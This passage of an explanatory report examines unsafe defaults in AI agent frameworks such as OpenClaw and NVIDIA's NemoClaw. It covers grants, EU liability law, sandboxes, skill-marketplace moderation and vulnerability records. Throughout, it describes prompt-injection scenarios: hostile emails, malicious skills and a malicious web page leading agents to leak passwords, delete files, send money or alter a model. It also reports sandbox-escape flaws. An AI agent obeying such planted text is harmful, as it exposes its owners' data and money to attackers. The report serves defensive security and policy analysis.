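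The funder should test what the program does, since a project could turn the setting on but still share the user's whole home folder. A tester could install the release on a clean computer, keep the default settings, and tell the agent to read a file of saved passwords. If the agent succeeded, the funder would withhold the payment.

In the model of the maintainer's decision, unsafe defaults cost each user an average of $5 a year, and the safe default causes $2 of inconvenience. Suppose the framework has 600,000 users and the new sandbox prevents half the harm. Users avoid $1.5 million in losses and bear $1.2 million in inconvenience, for a net gain of $300,000 in the first year, slightly more than the grant. With only 10,000 users, the gain would be $5,000 a year, less than the cost of support, so small frameworks would need to share a sandbox or adopt an existing one.

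The net gain depends heavily on how annoying the sandbox is. If the inconvenience to each user is valued at $2.50 a year (seven and a half minutes at $20 an hour), the net gain disappears however many users there are. At $1, it rises to $900,000. The funder should therefore spend generously on folder sharing and clear error messages.

Paying for the work might still not persuade the maintainers to make the change. They bear 1% of the harm, so the sandbox saves them $15,000, but they would lose $30,000 if 5% of users left and each was worth $1 to them. The funder would have to add more than $15,000 to the final payment to make the change worthwhile for the maintainers.

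Maintainers who believe in the permissive default may refuse even a grant that pays for all the work of sandboxing. A project that accepts the grant and keeps the sandbox on probably lacked the money or the incentive before, while one that refuses has some other reason for its default.

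## Liability and the European Union's rules for open-source software

Unlike a grant, a law that applies to maintainers is not optional. For many free frameworks, the main legal document so far has been the licence, which is partly meant to protect the maintainer from claims.

### What "as is" excludes

LangChain and OpenClaw both use the MIT licence, which offers software "as is". The authors do not promise that it works or suits any particular purpose, and they accept no liability for damage on any legal ground, including contract and negligence. The Apache License 2.0, which covers Log4j, has similar terms but makes an exception for liability that the law does not let anyone exclude, such as liability for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

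Those limits differ by country. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability in advance for harm they cause on purpose. A disclaimer may also have no effect on people who never accepted the licence, such as a client whose tax records are leaked by an accountant's agent.

Neither limit helps a client much against an unsafe default. The client would usually have to prove that the maintainer owed them a duty of care and broke it, and a maintainer who gave the program away and documented the setting has a reasonable defence. The licence therefore keeps the maintainer's share of the harm (*s* in the model of the maintainer's decision) close to what it would be if only reputation and complaints mattered.

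### The duty to ship a secure default

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. Annex I requires a "secure by default configuration" unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. It also requires protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface (fewer ways for an attacker to get in).

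PraisonAI's old server, which approved every caller, would almost certainly fail these requirements if a manufacturer sold it. OpenClaw's missing sandbox is a harder case because the annex does not mention sandboxes and its requirements depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A manufacturer with the same default could argue that the product is meant to run commands and that the login keeps strangers out.

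Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance on the Act, suggests a weakness in the argument. Manufacturers cannot use cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the available measures can't deal with a risk, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The prospect of losing users would not justify an unsafe default. A clear warning in the manual would not make the configuration secure either, although it might be enough to avoid a CVE number.

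A harmonised standard could make the duty more precise. Manufacturers who follow one can presume they comply with the requirements it covers. But according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), an article for French free-software developers, the EU had not listed a harmonised standard for the Act by September 2026.

Manufacturers that break the Annex I requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These requirements, including the rule on defaults, apply only from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are covered only if they are substantially modified, for example by adding a feature that increases the risk. Even then, Orrick notes, the manufacturer does not have to bring the whole product into compliance, so some old defaults could remain.

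Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on the market. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must alert the authorities within 24 hours, supply more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report no later than two weeks after a fix. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That could include an unsafe default, even if the project's own trust model excludes it.

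### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The full duties fall on manufacturers, and anyone who supplies software under their own name as part of a commercial activity counts as one. People who contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties. According to Orrick, whoever publishes a free project and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it.

The open-source steward falls between these two groups. It is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping that software viable. Some foundations and some companies are stewards, but an individual cannot be one because the Act reserves the role for legal persons.

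Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that fosters secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities, according to Springlex's copy of *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). They must also cooperate with national authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but they face no fines, according to the European Commission's page about free software. An authority can require a steward to correct a breach of these duties. The duties don't include secure defaults, so a steward could have a good policy and still publish a framework with the sandbox off.

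A steward may not control a project's defaults. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, points out that the Act assumes a steward imposes policies on a project, whereas open-source development is collaborative and decentralised. If a foundation ordered maintainers to turn on a sandbox, they might move the project elsewhere.

As a voluntary alternative, Article 25 lets the Commission set up programmes that attest to the security of free software. A company, a user or a public body could pay for a project's attestation. An attestation based on tests of default settings would help newcomers who cannot judge those settings themselves, in the way Akerlof expected guarantees and brand names to work. Fermigier reports that no such programme existed by September 2026.

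### When free software becomes commercial

The European Commission issued guidance on these categories on 27 July 2026 as C(2026) 5252. The guidance includes 67 practical examples and is not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. National authorities will probably follow it anyway. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects them to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

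Publishing code does not by itself make someone a manufacturer. In its March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), the European Commission excluded people who share free code in public repositories. Charging for the software makes them manufacturers. Using it to make money from other products or services can also do so, as can requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility.

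The Commission's guidance is more generous about donations than the preamble to the Act. The preamble treats donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless the recipient does not intend to make a profit. According to Orrick's summary, the Commission considers that a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. Donations become a problem when they are effectively a price, for instance if only donors can download the program.

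The preamble treats support fees as a possible sign of commercial activity if they exceed costs, but under the guidance, offering paid support, training or consultancy does not by itself make the software commercial. Earlier draft advice from an open-source working group, ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), described a ceiling on individuals' total income from donations and technical services. The guidance relaxes this, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might prefer the stricter reading.

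Under the preamble, how a project finances its development does not determine whether it is commercial, and neither do regular releases or contributions from manufacturers. A maintainer could therefore accept a grant to build a sandbox without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

### Compensation for people who suffer damage

The Cyber Resilience Act provides for fines but not compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for some kinds of damage without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though courts can presume either in some circumstances.

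The EU's product liability directive now treats software as a product, whether it runs on the owner's computer or as an online service, according to the text published by Lexaris. Source code alone does not count as a product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the company but not against the volunteer who wrote the component.

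Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability with an "as is" clause, and an attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce it. From December 2027, the secure-default rule may also help claimants, because courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

The directive covers only some of the harm an agent can do. Suppose a malicious email leads a home user's agent to delete family photographs, publish private letters and send €3,000 to a thief. The user could claim for the photographs, because the directive covers destroyed or corrupted private data. The letters and the money would probably fall outside it, since neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough by itself. Password theft, the most obvious danger of an agent without a sandbox, therefore supports a claim only if it leads to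 damage the directive covers. Businesses cannot claim at all, and individuals cannot claim for the loss of work files.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, as listed in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national rules.

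### Four hypothetical projects

The projects below are invented, and all four ship an agent that runs commands without a sandbox. The table shows how the rules would probably apply from December 2027.

| Project | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | Who must change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person publishes a free framework and takes €900 a month in donations | Outside the Act | Exempt | Nobody |
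| A foundation backed by companies publishes a free framework | Steward | Exempt if the supply is non-commercial | Nobody at the foundation |
| A start-up gives its framework away and sells hosting for it | Probably a manufacturer | Probably liable | The start-up |
| A firm builds a hobby framework into its paid expenses app | Manufacturer of the app | Liable for the whole app | The firm, in its own copy |

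The solo maintainer controls the releases but isn't selling anything. The donations would matter only if donors got access to the software or some of its features in return. Even if the software had a million users, neither law would require the maintainer to turn on a sandbox, and users harmed by the default could rely only on ordinary negligence law and the licence.

The foundation is a steward because it is an organisation that keeps the framework going and its backers use the framework in their products. Their money does not make the foundation commercial, as long as it spends everything it earns after costs on its non-profit aims. OpenClaw's foundation also has corporate backers that build on its framework. If it counts as a steward, the Act would require it to have a security policy, but it could still leave its sandbox off.

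The start-up is the hardest to classify. Its hosted version usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because customers use it remotely and do not install it. But people do install the free version, and the Act's preamble lists, as an example of commercial supply, providing a platform through which a manufacturer sells other services. If the framework offers to deploy each new agent to the start-up's paid servers, the start-up is probably a manufacturer under the Act.

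The start-up could argue that hosting is an optional extra, like support, or that the free framework is a "community version" of a paid product. Under the guidance, a company that offers nearly identical free and paid versions has only a steward's duties for the free one. The start-up would then have to secure any paid version that customers install, but could leave the free version's default unchanged. LangChain faces a similar question because of LangSmith, its paid platform.

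The expenses firm has the clearest duty. Its app must have a secure default, including in the parts the firm did not write, but the firm does not have to make the hobby framework comply as a separate product. It can turn on a sandbox in its copy of the framework without asking the hobbyist. If the framework has no sandbox, the firm must build one, add someone else's, or remove the shell from the app.

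### Does the pressure reach the original project?

The best argument for these rules is that they make companies that profit from the software pay for its security. The expenses firm can hire engineers, buy insurance and include the cost in its price, none of which the hobbyist can easily do. The firm also knows what its customers use the agent for, so it can choose a sandbox that disrupts their work less than a general-purpose framework's default would.

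Compensation alone may be too weak to change a default. In the model, a supplier with 10,000 users causes $50,000 of harm a year, and a safe default costs $2,000 of work. Assuming no users leave, the safe default is cheaper once the supplier bears more than 4% of the harm. Suppose the directive covers a fifth of the harm, and one in four of the people who suffer it wins full compensation. The supplier then bears 6% of the harm, including the 1% it already bears, and the safe default is cheaper. If only one in ten wins, the supplier bears 3%, or $1,500, which is less than the cost of the work. A 1% chance of a $100,000 fine would add an expected $1,000 and make the safe default cheaper.

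Some of the firm's effort may also benefit the original project. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they include a component in a product, even if the component is free. If they find a vulnerability in it, they must report it to the maintainer, fix it in their own product and, where appropriate, share the fix. The Act thus gives companies a reason to do security work that, under Varian's model, they would otherwise leave to others.

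Due diligence is better at finding bugs than intended defaults. The preamble suggests checking a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases, looking for the CE mark that shows compliance with EU rules, or running extra security tests. A framework like OpenClaw could pass the first two checks with its sandbox off, since vulnerability databases often omit intended defaults. The CE mark is unavailable for a steward's software. Only a security test of the default installation would reveal the problem. The firm could then change the setting in its own app without sending anything back to the original project, so people who download the framework directly would still get the same default.

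### Volunteers and the reward for staying uncommercial

The Commission's first proposal in 2022 alarmed free-software developers because its definition of commercial activity could have included them. Their concern was reasonable. Suppose the framework in the model is worth $20 a year to each of its 10,000 users after all losses, or $200,000 in total. Making the maintainer liable might produce a safe default and a net gain of $28,000. But if there is more than about a 12% chance that the maintainer abandons the project and nobody takes over, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

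The final Act largely avoids this by exempting individuals who don't monetise their projects. As a result, it also doesn't regulate the defaults of many small frameworks, including ones with many users. The potential harm depends more on how many people use the software and what the agent can reach than on whether the developer makes money from it.

Maintainers also have a reason to stay noncommercial, or at least unincorporated. According to Orrick, an individual who sells a paid version of a program has no duties for the free version, while a company in the same position has a steward's duties. A maintainer who wants to hire a security engineer might need to form a company, and would then take on legal duties that a less careful hobbyist avoids. A start-up could similarly move its free framework to a foundation. This is a poor incentive for a project that needs full-time staff to maintain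 a sandbox, although a steward's duties are light enough that few serious projects are likely to turn down funding to avoid them.

### The United States relies more on contracts and courts

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act. An "as is" clause there generally excludes implied warranties, and people harmed by software depend mostly on contracts and state liability law. Courts applying that law have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

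American policymakers, like European ones, have preferred not to hold volunteers liable. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but not the open-source developers whose components those companies used. Congress did not enact the proposal. After Log4Shell, the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that used Log4j, not its maintainers, that it could take legal action if they failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw.

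In autumn 2026 a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If such a bill became law, whether it applied to the maintainer of a free framework would depend on how it defined a developer. American companies that sell in the EU must follow the European rules there, and some may find it easier to ship one safe default everywhere than to maintain two.

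### The dispute over AI liability in the European Parliament

The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, which did not become law. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, two years after Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have covered claims by businesses and any kind of loss recognised by national law.

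The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Axel Voss, the centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on it, called this a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies with 27 different national systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, Digital Policy Alert reports in *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

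The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, who has to pay for the damage. She also wanted a law covering testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules and that those demanding more regulation were living on a different planet.

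Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the subject. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system makes its own decisions. The two positions are compatible, because existing law can cover part of the subject and still leave many victims without a practical claim.

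Most of the speakers' examples concerned large AI companies, but liability may be harder to prove with a free framework. If a hostile email leads an agent to leak a small company's customer list, the model followed the email, the framework ran the command without a sandbox, and the owner kept the default. The company cannot use the Product Liability Directive because it is a business, and under ordinary fault rules it would have to show which of the three parties was careless. A presumption of causation would help with part of that. But if the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer, the company may recover very little even if it wins.

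## Protection added by others: sandboxes, marketplaces and vulnerability records

A company that cannot recover its losses from a volunteer can still try to prevent them without waiting for the maintainers to change a default. It can run the framework in a sandbox built by someone else, or rent a machine that a hosting provider has already configured. Marketplaces can remove harmful add-ons, and published vulnerability records can put pressure on the maintainers.

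### NVIDIA's sandbox for OpenClaw

NVIDIA publishes two free programs, OpenShell and NemoClaw. OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox and controls its external connections. NemoClaw installs OpenShell, creates a new copy of OpenClaw inside the sandbox and applies a set of rules. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes these rules in detail.

If the agent in the invoice example tries to download an invoice from a supplier's website, OpenShell checks the address against a list of permitted ones. If the address is missing, OpenShell blocks the connection and prompts the owner to approve it. An approved address stays on the list until the owner deletes the sandbox and builds a new one. A rule can also name the program that may connect. For example, the ready-made rule for GitHub lets only Git connect, so a script the agent has just written cannot use the same permission.

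An agent in an OpenShell sandbox can write only to its own home folder and a temporary folder, and system folders are read-only, according to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026). The agent cannot loosen these limits while it runs. It also never receives the API key for the model, which OpenShell keeps outside the sandbox.

OpenShell prompts the operator for each new address rather than each command, so prompts should become rarer over time. If an operator approves 20 addresses in the first month and one a week after that, the first year's approvals take about 68 minutes at a minute each. At $50 an hour, that costs $57, compared with about $4,800 for the operator who approved every command.

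Risks remain even after the owner approves an address. If the address hosts many people's files, the agent can fetch anything stored there. NVIDIA also warns that data can leave through any permitted address.

### The wrapper's own defaults

NemoClaw's setup wizard offers several tiers of network access. The table shows three of them, as NVIDIA describes them.

| Tier | What the agent can reach without asking |
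|---|---|
| Restricted | Addresses on the basic list |
| Balanced (the default) | The basic list, plus services for downloading software packages and AI models |
| Personal | Any public or private network address on the two ports normally used for web traffic |

The default tier is looser than the strictest one. NVIDIA warns that the package services may supply malicious software. OpenShell does not inspect individual requests to npm, one of the largest of these services, because inspection would break a common version of Node. Log4j's maintainers also gave compatibility as their reason for a permissive default.

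NVIDIA recommends the Personal tier only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out an assistant that reads email from strangers. But this tier keeps the file limits and key protection, so it resembles the looser sandbox that OpenClaw's maintainers could offer by default. NVIDIA's version shows such a sandbox is possible, although it still depends on Docker.

In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described NemoClaw as alpha software and "not production-ready". It needed at least 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space. The installer creates a new OpenClaw installation, so an existing one stays as exposed as before. NVIDIA also notes that the network rules do not apply if someone starts the agent outside the path NemoClaw manages.

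In the model, an average user expects to lose $5 a year, so a wrapper that halves the risk saves $2.50 a year. If installing it takes an hour and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the savings take eight years to cover that time. A company that expects to lose $1,000 a year would save $500 a year, which would cover an hour's work at $50 in about five weeks.

A wrapper therefore appeals most to people with a lot to lose who already know that the sandbox is off. If 5% of the model's 10,000 users installed one and it halved their risk, it would prevent $1,250 of the $50,000 in annual harm. Turning the same protection on by default would prevent $25,000. NVIDIA's later work seems to be aimed at organisations too. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a combination of hardware and software for businesses, built around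 OpenShell.

### Flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell

A wrapper is more software to keep up to date. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) recorded that NemoClaw had not properly restricted the host computer's environment variables when it created a sandbox. These settings often hold passwords and keys, and hostile text could lead the agent to read them and send them out.

On 25 August, NVIDIA announced fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and OpenShell, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). One let an attacker escape from OpenShell's sandbox, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists its severity as 9.9 out of 10. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to install the updates.

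Another of the August flaws was an unsafe default. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NemoClaw could start a model server with no login that listened on every network address of the owner's computer. Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could use this server to alter the agent's model. PraisonAI's old server had the same two weaknesses. Since NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the world, this is further evidence that money doesn't prevent such defaults, even in a product built for security.

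An attacker who escapes from a sandbox may gain little more than they would have had without one. The open model server, however, added a risk that someone running OpenClaw alone with a hosted model would not have had. NVIDIA also listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so owners had to check for the exact code change to confirm the repair.

NVIDIA has since tightened at least one default. From version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, OpenShell's gateway will not start unless the owner has configured a login method, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

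### Machines with the settings already chosen

A hosting provider can set up a framework once and give every customer a copy. NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws* offers a free cloud machine with NemoClaw already installed, for use with OpenClaw, LangChain's Deep Agents or Hermes Agent. Newcomers get a sandbox without having to install Docker or know that OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default.

The same page has a second free machine that runs ordinary OpenClaw "without the security layer". NVIDIA promotes it as the fastest way to get started, so someone in a hurry will probably choose it. It is still safer in one way than installing OpenClaw at home, because the agent cannot reach files on the owner's laptop, but the agent can misuse any email or work account the owner connects.

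The provider prepares the machine and keeps it current, so the customer spends almost no time on either. Hosting therefore reaches beginners better than a separate wrapper does, but only those who use that provider. The protection also depends on the provider rebuilding its images, because a machine copied from an old image comes with old flaws.

Packaging can also make a default less safe. OpenClaw's container images, for example, listen on an exposed address instead of loopback. A provider that copied such an image and left out the login would expose all its customers.

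### Checking add-ons in ClawHub

Agents can also acquire skills written by strangers through ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. A malicious skill can misuse any access the agent already has, so the lack of a sandbox makes it more dangerous.

ClawHub's moderators try to keep such skills away from everyone who uses the marketplace. OpenClaw says they closed more than 700 moderation issues in about a month in spring 2026. Around 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. At 15 minutes each, the appeals would have taken 115 hours, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. Tencent and Convex, a software company, have helped the moderators.

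Those figures don't show how accurate the check is, because OpenClaw did not publish how many skills it scanned or how many it flagged correctly. Even a fairly good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 200 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 670 skills, of which 490 would be harmless.

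The example also shows why counts of malicious skills can differ without anyone making a mistake. On the same day, one company could report 670 suspicious skills while another checked those skills by hand and reported 180 malicious ones. If the moderators then removed those 180, a third company that inspected every skill a week later would find only the 20 that the scanner had missed. Counts are comparable only if they cover the same date and apply the same standard of proof.

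A stricter scanner catches more malicious skills, leaving fewer for users to discover, but it also leads to more appeals, and honest authors may stop publishing if their work keeps disappearing. OpenClaw's installer, which has blocked plugins with critical scan findings since March, can also help people who install from outside ClawHub. However, a scan only predicts what an add-on will do, while a sandbox limits the damage if that prediction is wrong.

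### What vulnerability records leave out

A CVE record takes little work to publish and can affect thousands of companies. Public databases copy the record, and companies' scanning tools then flag every program that contains the affected version. The developers of those programs ask for a fix or look for a replacement. The maintainer then bears a larger share of the harm, as happened with LangChain's CVEs before LangChain required users to opt in to running code.

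This pressure mostly comes from organisations that scan their software, which few home users do. A record also doesn't guarantee a fix. About a fifth of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had none at the time.

They used a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to label the 100 advisories they read closely. The most common label was supply chain, meaning a risk from outside models, data, tools or software components. It applied to 44 advisories, more than twice as many as either excessive autonomy or prompt injection. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. Ten had both prompt injection and excessive autonomy, as when hostile text reaches a model that can run commands.

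The official records have no field for the model's role, so the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out which were built around language models. They found that 33 had little or nothing to do with language models.

The description of NemoClaw's April flaw mentions prompt injection, but OSV's field for the type of weakness lists only CWE-497, a general category for exposing sensitive system information. A company that searched by category would learn that data could leak, but not that an email might cause the leak.

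The study's percentages are based on published advisories found by keyword search, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of attack happens. They also leave out defaults that maintainers said were intentional, which often get no vulnerability record for a scanner to find. In the MCP dispute, for example, the affected applications received CVE numbers but the official kits did not.

NVIDIA's model server received a CVE number, even though NemoClaw's own code had started it with the unsafe default, largely because NVIDIA agreed that the behaviour was wrong. CVEs are therefore more useful for speeding up a change the supplier already accepts than for settling an argument about a default.

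A separate register of defaults could avoid that argument. For each release, it could list whether a new installation requires a login, uses a sandbox and asks before running commands, without calling any of these defaults a vulnerability. A company could then reject frameworks that don't use a sandbox by default, as it can now reject packages with known CVEs. Agent Security Index already notes the new login requirement in its OpenShell entry.

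### Guidance and forks

Maintainers are free to ignore official advice. In their May 2026 guide for the Open Source Security Foundation and the CNCF, Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend "default deny" and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. They do not specify what an agent framework should allow when first installed, and most of their advice to maintainers is about AI-written code and vulnerability reports. The US security agencies went somewhat further in their guidance on MCP's local connection by criticising a specific design.

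The guide's advice on threat models could have more effect on defaults. It recommends that maintainers write down what they are building, how it can break, what they will do about it and how well they did. A maintainer who answers honestly for an agent that reads email would have to consider prompt injection, but could then list it as the owner's responsibility and leave the sandbox off.

Aniszczyk and colleagues also expect more companies to fork projects (maintain their own modified copies) when the original maintainers cannot meet the deadlines in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A company can make any default in its fork safer without permission, and everyone who installs the fork gets that setting. The guide warns that several competing forks would confuse users about which one has the latest security fixes. The company would also have to copy each later fix from the original into its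 fork. For OpenClaw, whose maintainers published 535 advisories in under four months, that could be far more work than changing the sandbox setting.
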